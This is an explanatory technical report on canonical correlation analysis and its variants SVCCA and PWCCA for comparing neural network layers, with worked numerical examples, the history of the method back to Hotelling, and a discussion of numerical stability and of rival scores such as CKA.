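# Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA for comparing neural networks

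## Why two layers cannot be compared neuron by neuron

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for finding what two sets of measurements have in common. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used it and two variants, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), to compare the insides of neural networks.

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a single number, its activation, usually by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applying a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the last layer's outputs suit the task. The activations of the layers between input and output make up the network's representation of the input. Nobody designs these representations, so researchers have to measure them to find out whether two networks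 trained from different random weights end up with the same ones, or when during training a given layer stops changing.

Most neurons in one network have no close counterpart in the other, so pairing neurons across the two networks and measuring how well each pair agrees fails for most of them.

### Looking for matching neurons

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged, so neuron 7 in one network has no reason to resemble neuron 7 in another. Any neuron-by-neuron comparison therefore has to match the neurons first. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with four image classifiers of identical design, which differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled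 photographs. They matched each neuron to the one in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated best with its own.

Some pairs of neurons matched almost perfectly. But 17% of the neurons in the first convolutional layer (which applies the same small filters at every position in the image) had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

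Language models give similar results. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every neuron in one copy of GPT-2 with every neuron in four others, again differing only in their random start, over 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other network's neurons, so a neuron counted as matched only if it correlated much better with an actual neuron than with a random mixture. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed their threshold of 0.5; in the small one, about 4% did. The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but a moderately different one is unlikely to make most neurons count as matched.

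The problem persists in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The count grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many matched ones, and the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The matched neurons respond more selectively than the rest, and increasingly so as models grow, but they are a poor basis for judging a whole layer.

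When a neuron has no partner in the other network, the two networks may hold different information, or the same information spread differently over their neurons. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that one network might use six neurons to cover variation among human faces where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a partner. They tested the idea by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the next three layers, prediction was poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had gone wrong.

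A made-up example shows how spreading can hide perfect agreement. Suppose networks A and B each have a layer with two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in A and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in B, and both networks receive the same four inputs.

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

Neuron $x_2$ correlates with $y_1$ at 0.32 and with $y_2$ at −0.32, so someone matching neurons by correlation would find no close match for it in network B. Yet $(y_1 - y_2)/2$ equals $x_2$ on every input, and $(y_1 + y_2)/6$ equals $x_1$. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer of network B can compute from $y_1$ and $y_2$ anything that the next layer of network A can compute from $x_1$ and $x_2$.

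### Neurons as vectors, layers as subspaces

The two halves of the table are *activation matrices*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought CCA to deep networks, represents each neuron by its column, the list of its responses over a fixed set of inputs. If the set has 50 images, as in the plain-language account *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017), the neuron is a list of 50 numbers, or a vector in 50-dimensional space. In practice the set is much larger. The more familiar vector, which holds all of a layer's activations on one input, is a row of the matrix.

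A layer is then the *subspace* that its neurons' vectors span, which contains every weighted sum of those vectors. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are arrows in four-dimensional space that span a plane. The arrows $y_1$ and $y_2$ point in other directions but span the same plane, so the two layers are identical as subspaces even though their individual neurons differ. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) likewise justifies working with groups of neurons on the grounds that a weighted sum plus a constant follows each layer, so two groups that differ only by such a transformation have in effect learned the same thing.

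Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy regression task and plotted the activations of each network's most active neurons across the dataset. These curves look unrelated, but the curves for the combinations of neurons that SVCCA picks out are almost indistinguishable apart from a flipped sign. The researchers also show a similar pair of plots for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. SVCCA picks these combinations because they agree most closely, so the plots establish that the networks share something, but not how much.

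Convolutional layers require one more decision, because each filter produces an activation at every position in the image. One can treat each filter (or *channel*) as a single neuron, with a separate row for each position in each image, or treat each channel at each position as a separate neuron, with one row per image. With 1,000 images and 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, the first arrangement gives a matrix of 64,000 rows by 64 columns, and the second gives 1,000 rows by 4,096 columns. Raghu and colleagues recommend the first for comparing the same layer across networks or training times, where positions correspond, and the second for comparing different layers.

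### The linear algebra the scores rest on

*Centring* a matrix means subtracting each column's mean from its entries, leaving only variation around the mean. If the raw activations of $y_1$ were 9, 7, 3 and 1, their mean would be 5 and centring would give the column in the table. Every activation matrix from here on has centred columns.

The *covariance* of two centred columns is the average product of their entries. For $y_1$ and $y_2$, all four products are 8, so the covariance is 8. The covariance of a column with itself is its *variance*, here 10 for each neuron. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives $8/10 = 0.8$. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two columns, viewed as vectors.

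The *rank* of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its columns span. A third neuron in network B equal to $y_1 + y_2$ would add a column but leave the rank at 2. Rank cannot exceed the number of inputs, and centring lowers this limit by one, so with four inputs even a layer of a thousand neurons has rank at most 3.

An *orthonormal basis* for a subspace is a set of vectors that span it, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. In the example, halving $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the orthonormal basis vectors $(½, ½, -½, -½)$ and $(½, -½, ½, -½)$ for the plane. Both layers span this plane, so the same basis works for both.

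*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) finds an orthonormal basis and also ranks its directions by importance. It writes any matrix as a product, $Y = U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of $V$ are weights for combining neurons, and the columns of $U$ are the resulting patterns over the inputs, rescaled to length 1. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the *singular values*, which are the patterns' lengths before rescaling. For a centred activation matrix, these directions are its *principal components*. In network B, the first component comes from adding the two neurons, $(y_1 + y_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the second from subtracting them, $(y_1 - y_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The squared singular values are 72 and 8, which sum to 80, so the first component explains 90% of the layer's variance and the second 10%. This fraction is called the *variance explained*. In network A, the two neurons vary equally and are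 uncorrelated, so any two perpendicular directions explain 50% each.

An *invertible linear map* replaces $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is a square matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. It may stretch, shear or rotate the activations. The layers in the example are related in this way:

$$Y = XA, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the next layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, with weights $W$, constants $\beta$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, then replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves its output unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$.

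An *orthogonal map* is the special case in which $A$ only rotates or reflects, so $A^{\mathsf T}A = I$, the identity matrix. Reordering the neurons is one example. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that orthogonal maps preserve the distances and angles between inputs, while invertible linear maps in general do not. In network A, input 1 is at distance 2 from both input 2 and input 3. In network B, it is three times as far from input 3 as from input 2 (8.49 against 2.83), so the map between the layers, though invertible, is not orthogonal. CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear map and therefore treats these two layers as the same, a choice that other researchers dispute.

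The main rival score, linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, gives directions with more variance more weight, and ignores orthogonal maps and overall rescaling but not uneven stretching, so it scores the two layers in the example at 0.78 where CCA scores them at 1.

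### From school tests to deep networks

The statistician Harold Hotelling developed CCA in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). He wanted to relate one group of measurements to another, such as mental test scores to physical traits, in a way that would not depend on how anyone combined the measurements within each group. For instance, replacing two test scores with two different weighted sums of them should not change the result. He proved that the canonical correlations, and quantities computed from them, are the only features of the covariances that stay the same under all such recombinations. Any covariance-based measure for comparing two layers that is unaffected by invertible linear maps of both must therefore be computed from their canonical correlations.

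Hotelling's first worked example used two reading tests and two arithmetic tests taken by 140 seventh-grade children. The canonical correlations were 0.3945 and 0.0688. The smaller one was less than its standard error of 0.0848, and Hotelling concluded that reading and arithmetic shared one common factor, as far as those data could show. He also described the geometry that Raghu and colleagues would use 81 years later, in which each variable is a point in a space with one dimension per observation, each group of variables defines a flat subspace, and correlations are cosines of angles. He had introduced principal component analysis, the other method used in SVCCA, in 1933 (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Hotelling, Harold*).

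Neuroscientists applied CCA to artificial networks before machine-learning researchers did. In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, to reproduce the muscle activity of monkeys reaching for targets. They then used CCA to compare the networks' internal activity with recordings from the monkeys' motor cortex. A network trained to favour simple solutions reached an average canonical correlation of 0.74 with the recordings, compared with 0.49 to 0.59 for four alternatives. One was an untrained network, which they included because almost any two datasets correlate to some degree. Before applying CCA, they also reduced both datasets to ten principal components, to stop it from finding high correlations in directions with hardly any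 variance. SVCCA, introduced two years later, includes the same precaution in its definition.

Li and colleagues published their neuron matching method in the same year, and Raghu and colleagues cite it as the work they were moving on from. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) then introduced PWCCA.

### Notation

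Throughout, $X$ is an $n \times p_1$ activation matrix and $Y$ is an $n \times p_2$ activation matrix. Their rows correspond to the same $n$ inputs, and their columns correspond to the neurons in each layer. Every column is centred, and $X$ represents the narrower layer, so $p_1 \le p_2$. These conventions follow Kornblith and colleagues. The symbol $\rho_i$ denotes the $i$-th largest canonical correlation.

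The original papers use different conventions from this report. Morcos and colleagues put neurons in rows and inputs in columns, as does the appendix to the SVCCA paper, so products such as $XA$ appear there with the transformation on the left. Morcos and colleagues also report most of their results as a distance, 1 minus the similarity. A value of 0.3 in their plots therefore corresponds to a similarity of 0.7, and a falling curve means that two layers are becoming more similar.

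## How CCA finds the best-correlated directions

CCA compares two layers by taking a weighted sum of each layer's neurons, rather than matching single neurons, and choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs.

Ordinary regression finds the best predictor of a fixed quantity. Hotelling presented CCA as an extension that also chooses the quantity, by finding the combination of the second set of variables that the first set predicts most accurately. If layer $Y$ had only one neuron, there would be no combination to choose on that side, and CCA would reduce to a regression of that neuron on $X$.

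### Maximising the correlation

Let $a$ be a list of $p_1$ weights for the neurons of $X$, and $b$ a list of $p_2$ weights for those of $Y$. The weighted sums $Xa$ and $Yb$ are then columns of $n$ numbers. Write $C_{XX} = X^{\mathsf T}X/n$ and $C_{YY} = Y^{\mathsf T}Y/n$ for the covariances within each layer, and $C_{XY} = X^{\mathsf T}Y/n$ for those between layers. CCA looks for the $a$ and $b$ that maximise

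$$\mathrm{corr}(Xa, Yb) = \frac{a^{\mathsf T} C_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T} C_{XX}\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\mathsf T} C_{YY}\, b}}.$$

The definition of CCA has hardly changed since 1936. Lu, Wang and colleagues give the same formula in their 2025 survey of large pretrained models, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. They find CCA useful for comparing closely related representations, but add that researchers often prefer CKA.

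Doubling $a$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the proportions of the weights matter. Hotelling removed this freedom by requiring $Xa$ and $Yb$ to have variance 1, and then maximised the numerator with Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. The solution satisfies

$$C_{XY}\, b = \rho\, C_{XX}\, a, \qquad C_{XY}^{\mathsf T}\, a = \rho\, C_{YY}\, b,$$

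where $\rho$ is the correlation itself. The first equation makes $a$ proportional to the regression weights for predicting $Yb$ from $X$, and the second does the same for $b$ in the other direction. At the solution, then, each sum is the best linear predictor of the other, up to scale.

Morcos and colleagues solve the problem by a change of variables. They substitute

$$a = C_{XX}^{-1/2} u, \qquad b = C_{YY}^{-1/2} v,$$

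where $C_{XX}^{-1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is the inverse of $C_{XX}$. This is *whitening*: the columns of $X C_{XX}^{-1/2}$ all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{u^{\mathsf T} M v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad M = C_{XX}^{-1/2}\, C_{XY}\, C_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

The covariances within each layer have gone from the denominator, which now contains only the lengths of $u$ and $v$. The matrix $M$ is the whitened cross-covariance, and its singular value decomposition solves the problem. If $M$ has singular values $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, with left singular vectors $u_i$ and right singular vectors $v_i$, then for any $u$ and $v$ of length 1

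$$u^{\mathsf T} M v = \sum_i \rho_i\, (u_i^{\mathsf T} u)(v_i^{\mathsf T} v) \le \rho_1.$$

The inequality holds because the absolute values of the products $(u_i^{\mathsf T} u)(v_i^{\mathsf T} v)$ sum to at most 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality holds when $u = u_1$ and $v = v_1$. The largest singular value is therefore the first canonical correlation, and the weights $a_1 = C_{XX}^{-1/2}u_1$ and $b_1 = C_{YY}^{-1/2}v_1$ produce it.

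To find a second pair, CCA repeats the search but requires $Xa_2$ to be uncorrelated with $Xa_1$, and $Yb_2$ with $Yb_1$. Without this rule it would return the first pair again. The covariance of $Xa_1$ and $Xa_2$ is $a_1^{\mathsf T} C_{XX}\, a_2 = u_1^{\mathsf T} u_2$, so in whitened coordinates the rule requires $u_2$ to be at right angles to $u_1$. The best remaining choice is the second pair of singular vectors, with correlation $\rho_2$. Later pairs follow in the same way, and the search ends after $p_1$ pairs, when the narrower layer has no directions left, assuming that no neuron is an exact weighted sum of others in its layer. Because $u_i^{\mathsf T} M v_j = 0$ whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, each canonical variable correlates only with its partner in the other layer.

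### A small example

Take four inputs and three patterns of response over them, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other two:

$$e_1 = \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1), \quad e_2 = \tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1), \quad e_3 = \tfrac12(1, -1, -1, 1).$$

Layer $X$ has the neurons $x_1 = 10e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. Layer $Y$ has the neurons $y_1 = 10e_1$ and $y_2 = 0.6e_2 + 0.8e_3$.

| Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
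|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.1 |

The layers share one strong neuron exactly, and each also has a faint one. Both within-layer covariance matrices are diagonal, with entries 25 and 0.25, so whitening divides the first neuron of each layer by 5 and the second by 0.5. The cross-covariance matrix is diagonal too, with entries 25 and 0.15. Hence

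$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac15 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac15 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6. In this tidy case the canonical variables are the neurons themselves, apart from their scale. Four inputs are far too few for a real comparison, since any two layers of rank 2 would then have at least one canonical correlation of 1, but they keep the arithmetic short.

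### Correlations as angles between subspaces

Whitening is only one way to reach the canonical correlations. Let $Q_X$ be a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis for the subspace that the neurons of $X$ span, and $Q_Y$ the same for $Y$. Any weighted sum $Xa$ equals $Q_X s$ for some list of coordinates $s$, and likewise $Yb = Q_Y t$. Multiplying by an orthonormal basis preserves length, so

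$$\mathrm{corr}(Xa, Yb) = \frac{s^{\mathsf T}\, Q_X^{\mathsf T} Q_Y\, t}{\lVert s \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}.$$

This has the same form as before, with $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$ in place of $M$, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$. Whitening uses the particular basis $Q_X = X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1/2}$, and likewise for $Q_Y$, which makes $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$ equal to $M$.

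Björck and Golub (1973) proved this result in geometric terms in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*. The first *principal angle* between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The canonical correlations are the cosines of these angles. In the example, $Q_X$ has columns $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $Q_Y$ has columns $e_1$ and $0.6e_2 + 0.8e_3$. The two layers span planes that meet along $e_1$ at an angle of 53.1°, whose cosine is 0.6.

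A cosine changes very little near 0°, so high canonical correlations can look closer to perfect than they are. A correlation of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7°, and 0.9 corresponds to 26°. Björck and Golub recommend computing the sine instead when an angle is small.

The principal angles are always unique, but the vectors that form them may not be. If two canonical correlations are equal, any rotation of the tied canonical variables is an equally good solution. When a layer is compared with itself, every correlation is 1 and the canonical variables are arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to read meaning into any one of them.

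The main practical advantage of the second route is accuracy. Whitening starts by computing $X^{\mathsf T}X$, which squares the layer's singular values and can lose information to rounding. Suppose a layer had the two neurons $10e_1 + 0.001e_2$ and $10e_1 - 0.001e_2$. Their activations are 5.0005 or 4.9995 in size, and single precision, with about seven significant digits, is enough to distinguish these values. But the entries of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ are 100.000001 and 99.999999, which all round to 100. The rounded matrix has rank 1 and no inverse, and the direction $e_2$ is lost. Björck and Golub avoid this by computing $Q_X$ directly from $X$ with a *QR decomposition*, which writes $X$ as an orthonormal basis times a triangular matrix, $X = Q_X R_X$.

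### Why invertible maps change nothing

The subspace form also gives a short proof that CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps. For any invertible $A$:

1. $(XA)a = X(Aa)$, so every weighted sum of the new neurons is a weighted sum of the old ones.
2. $Xa = (XA)(A^{-1}a)$, so every weighted sum of the old neurons is a weighted sum of the new ones.
3. The two layers therefore span the same subspace, and $Q_X$, $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$ and its singular values can all stay as they were.

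The same holds for $Y$. Centring removes any constant added to a neuron, so shifts make no difference either.

A QR program might return different orthonormal bases for $X$ and $XA$, but Kornblith and colleagues show that two orthonormal bases for the same subspace differ only by an orthogonal map, which doesn't change the singular values. They use this to turn any similarity score that is unchanged by orthogonal maps into one that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps, by replacing each layer with an orthonormal basis before computing the score.

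Raghu and colleagues demonstrated the property on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took one of the most active neurons in its second-to-last layer and permuted, rotated and rescaled it together with two others until the original pattern of activations was unrecognisable. CCA between the distorted set and the original recovered the pattern.

In the example above, multiplying $x_1$ by a thousand, or replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their sum and difference, would leave the canonical correlations at 1 and 0.6.

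### From a list of correlations to one score

A comparison of two layers with 500 neurons each produces 500 canonical correlations, and researchers usually want a single number. Raghu and colleagues average them. Kornblith and colleagues consider both this average and the average of the squares:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1} \rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1} \rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T} Q_X \rVert_F^2}{p_1}.$$

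The first is *mean CCA* and the second is *mean squared CCA*, which statisticians also call Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination. The sum of squares without the division by $p_1$ is *Pillai's trace*, which several statistics packages report. In the example, mean CCA is $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80$ and mean squared CCA is $(1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68$.

Mean squared CCA is a little easier to compute because it uses the squared entries of $Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X$ instead of its singular values. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the fraction of variance in the columns of $Q_X$, the whitened layer, that a linear regression on $Y$ explains. In the example, $Y$ predicts $e_1$ perfectly and explains 36% of the variance of $e_2$, so mean squared CCA is the average of 100% and 36%, which is 68%.

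Other summaries use products instead of averages. Hotelling's vector correlation is the product of the canonical correlations, which is 0.6 here. Wilks' lambda, a standard test statistic for whether two sets of variables are independent, is the product of the terms $1 - \rho_i^2$. Both are poor choices for wide layers because a single direction can make the product 0 regardless of the others. An unmatched direction does this to Hotelling's vector correlation, and a perfectly matched direction does it to Wilks' lambda, for which 0 indicates complete dependence. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, work on neural representations has settled on the two averages.

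Averages lose information too, as three made-up lists of four canonical correlations illustrate:

| Canonical correlations | Mean CCA | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the layers share half their directions exactly, and the rest are uncorrelated. In the other two rows, all the paired directions are partly correlated. Mean CCA is the same for the first and second rows, and mean squared CCA is the same for the first and third. Reporting both numbers helps, but plotting the sorted list of correlations is better.

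Dividing by the size of the narrower layer also hides how much of the wider layer has no counterpart in the narrower one, and whether that part matters. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both B and C contain all of A. The other 150 dimensions of B are noise, while those of C carry useful information that A lacks. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 in both cases, so both averages are 1, even though three-quarters of each wider layer has no counterpart in A.

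The biggest omission is that the mean correlation ignores how much variance each direction carries. In the running example, $x_2$ carries about 1% of the variance of layer $X$. Yet its correlation of 0.6 counts as much as the perfect correlation between the neurons that carry the other 99%, and it lowers the score from 1 to 0.80. Morcos and colleagues object to the plain mean for this reason. They expect it to underestimate similarity because it weights every pair equally, while trained networks often do not need all of a layer's dimensions to perform well.

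A neuron with low variance can still be important, though, because the next layer can give it a large weight. CCA treats the two neurons equally because its inputs don't show which of them the network uses.

### Why faint directions make the result fragile

Whitening divides every direction by its own standard deviation, and so it magnifies the faintest directions most, along with any noise in them. The usual measure of this danger is the *condition number*, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Björck and Golub derived a bound on the damage. Suppose an error in $X$ has relative size $\varepsilon_X$ (its largest singular value divided by that of $X$), and similarly for $Y$. Then, for small errors, no canonical correlation changes by more than about

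$$\bigl(\varepsilon_X\, \mathrm{cond}(X) + \varepsilon_Y\, \mathrm{cond}(Y)\bigr)\, \sin\theta_{\max},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle.

Layer $X$ in the example has singular values 10 and 1, so its condition number is 10. Adding $0.1e_3$ to $x_2$, an error of relative size 1%, raises the second canonical correlation from 0.60 to 0.68, close to the largest change the bound allows ($0.01 \times 10 \times 0.8 = 0.08$).

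Now suppose $x_2$ is $0.1e_2$ instead of $e_2$. The canonical correlations are still exactly 1 and 0.6, because rescaling a neuron is an invertible map. But the condition number is now 100, and the same error turns $x_2$ into $0.1e_2 + 0.1e_3$, whose correlation with $y_2$ is 0.99. If the error had the opposite sign, the correlation would be 0.14. Mean CCA would therefore be 0.99 or 0.57, depending on the sign of an error one-hundredth the size of the layer's main signal.

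A large condition number can be harmless. Rescaling the neurons changes the condition number but not the subspace, so Björck and Golub suggest judging a matrix after scaling its columns to equal length. Both versions of $X$ then have a condition number of 1. This is the right measure for rounding errors, which shrink along with the neuron. But it underestimates the effect of noise that has the same absolute size in every neuron, as in the example, because rescaling a neuron with small activations magnifies its noise too. Near-duplicate neurons are a problem for both kinds of error, since no rescaling can separate them.

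*Perturbation analysis of the canonical correlations of matrix pairs* gives more examples in which a small relative change to the matrices does not lead to a small relative change in their canonical correlations.

In the extreme case, a neuron outputs zero for every input or exactly duplicates another, and $X^{\mathsf T}X$ has no inverse. Real data rarely has such a clear cutoff, so the researcher must choose how little variance a direction can have before CCA ignores it. SVCCA discards low-variance directions before applying CCA.

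### Canonical ridge

An alternative is to fade the faint directions out gradually. *Canonical ridge*, a form of CCA that dates from 1976, adds a penalty on large weights. Kornblith and colleagues write it as the maximisation of

$$\frac{a^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}Y\,b}{\sqrt{\lVert Xa\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert a\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert Yb\rVert^2 + \kappa\lVert b\rVert^2}},$$

with the usual orthogonality rule adjusted to match. With $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary CCA. A faint direction needs large weights to produce a canonical variable of any size, so a positive $\kappa$ penalises it more than a strong one.

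The maximum is no longer a correlation, and it shrinks towards 0 as $\kappa$ grows, so a usable similarity score needs a normalising factor. Let $\lambda_i$ be the squared singular values of $X$, and $q_i$ the patterns over the inputs that belong to its principal components (the columns of $U$ in its singular value decomposition). Let $\lambda'_j$ and $q'_j$ be the same for $Y$. One of the normalisations that Kornblith and colleagues consider gives

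$$S(\kappa) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_i\, w'_j\, (q_i^{\mathsf T} q'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j'^2}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \quad w'_j = \frac{\lambda'_j}{\lambda'_j + \kappa}.$$

Every version of this score compares each principal component of one layer with each principal component of the other, and $\kappa$ controls only how much each component counts. At $\kappa = 0$ all the weights are 1, and the result is mean squared CCA (multiplied by $\sqrt{p_1/p_2}$ if the layers differ in width). As $\kappa$ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to variance, and the result is linear CKA. For the running example:

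| $\kappa$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | $S(\kappa)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.994 |
| ∞ (linear CKA) | proportional to 100 | proportional to 1 | 0.9999 |

The same two layers score anything from 0.68 to almost 1, depending on how much weight the faint pair receives.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a related family of distances that use varying amounts of whitening, from full to none. With full whitening and layers of equal width, the distance is the angle whose cosine is mean CCA (36.9° in the example). Unlike $1 - \bar\rho$, this angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two layers is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

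Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless advise against canonical ridge for exploratory comparisons. It requires choosing $\kappa$, and doing so by cross-validation (testing candidate values on held-out data) takes a lot of computation and makes the score depend on the number of examples. They also argue that the penalty's purpose is to make a mapping between two representations work better on new data, and that it makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

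## SVCCA: dropping low-variance directions first

Canonical ridge gradually reduces the weight of low-variance directions, while SVCCA removes them. Raghu and colleagues combined two older methods, SVD and CCA, because neither was enough alone. SVD ranks a layer's directions by variance but cannot match them with directions in another layer. CCA can match them, but it gives a direction with a millionth of the variance the same weight as one with half of it.

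### The algorithm

SVCCA takes two centred activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ and proceeds in four steps.

1. Compute the SVD of each layer separately, $X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^{\mathsf T}$ and $Y = U_Y \Sigma_Y V_Y^{\mathsf T}$.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest number of leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance. Call these numbers $k_X$ and $k_Y$.
3. Run CCA on the retained directions.
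4. Average the canonical correlations.

The columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are already orthonormal, so step 3 needs no whitening. Let $\tilde U_X$ be the first $k_X$ columns of $U_X$, and $\tilde U_Y$ the first $k_Y$ columns of $U_Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{\min(k_X, k_Y)} \sum_i \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \text{the } i\text{-th singular value of } \tilde U_X^{\mathsf T}\, \tilde U_Y.$$

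Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, use this compact form to compare language models.

The denominator is probably the number of retained directions. Raghu and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller layer, which could also mean its number of neurons before the cut. But they describe the score as the average over aligned directions, and Kornblith and colleagues divide by the number of retained directions when they restate it. If the denominator were the number of neurons, a layer compared with itself would score below 1 whenever step 2 removed any directions.

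In the running example, the singular values of each layer are 10 and 1. Their squares are 100 and 1, so the first direction explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, just above the 99% threshold. SVCCA therefore keeps only $e_1$ in each layer and gives a score of 1.0, while mean CCA gives 0.80.

Dropping low-variance directions also makes the score less sensitive to small errors. When $x_2$ was as small as $0.1e_2$, a small error could move mean CCA to either 0.99 or 0.57. SVCCA drops $x_2$ and stays at 1.0 in both cases. More generally, step 2 limits the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest retained singular value to the smallest. Step 2 stops as soon as the retained directions reach 99% of the variance, so before the last one is added they carry less than 99%. The last retained direction and all the weaker ones therefore carry more than 1% together. A layer with $p$ neurons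 has at most $p$ of these directions, and the last retained one is the strongest of them, so it carries more than $1/(100p)$ of the variance. The condition number is therefore below $10\sqrt{p}$, or about 226 for a layer with 512 neurons.

Near the threshold, a small change in variance can change the SVCCA score sharply. If $x_2$ and $y_2$ were both 1% larger, the first direction would explain 98.99% of the variance, so SVCCA would keep both directions and its score would fall from 1.0 to 0.80. Mean CCA would stay at 0.80. The SVCCA score jumps because SVCCA uses variance only to decide which directions to keep, then counts those directions equally.

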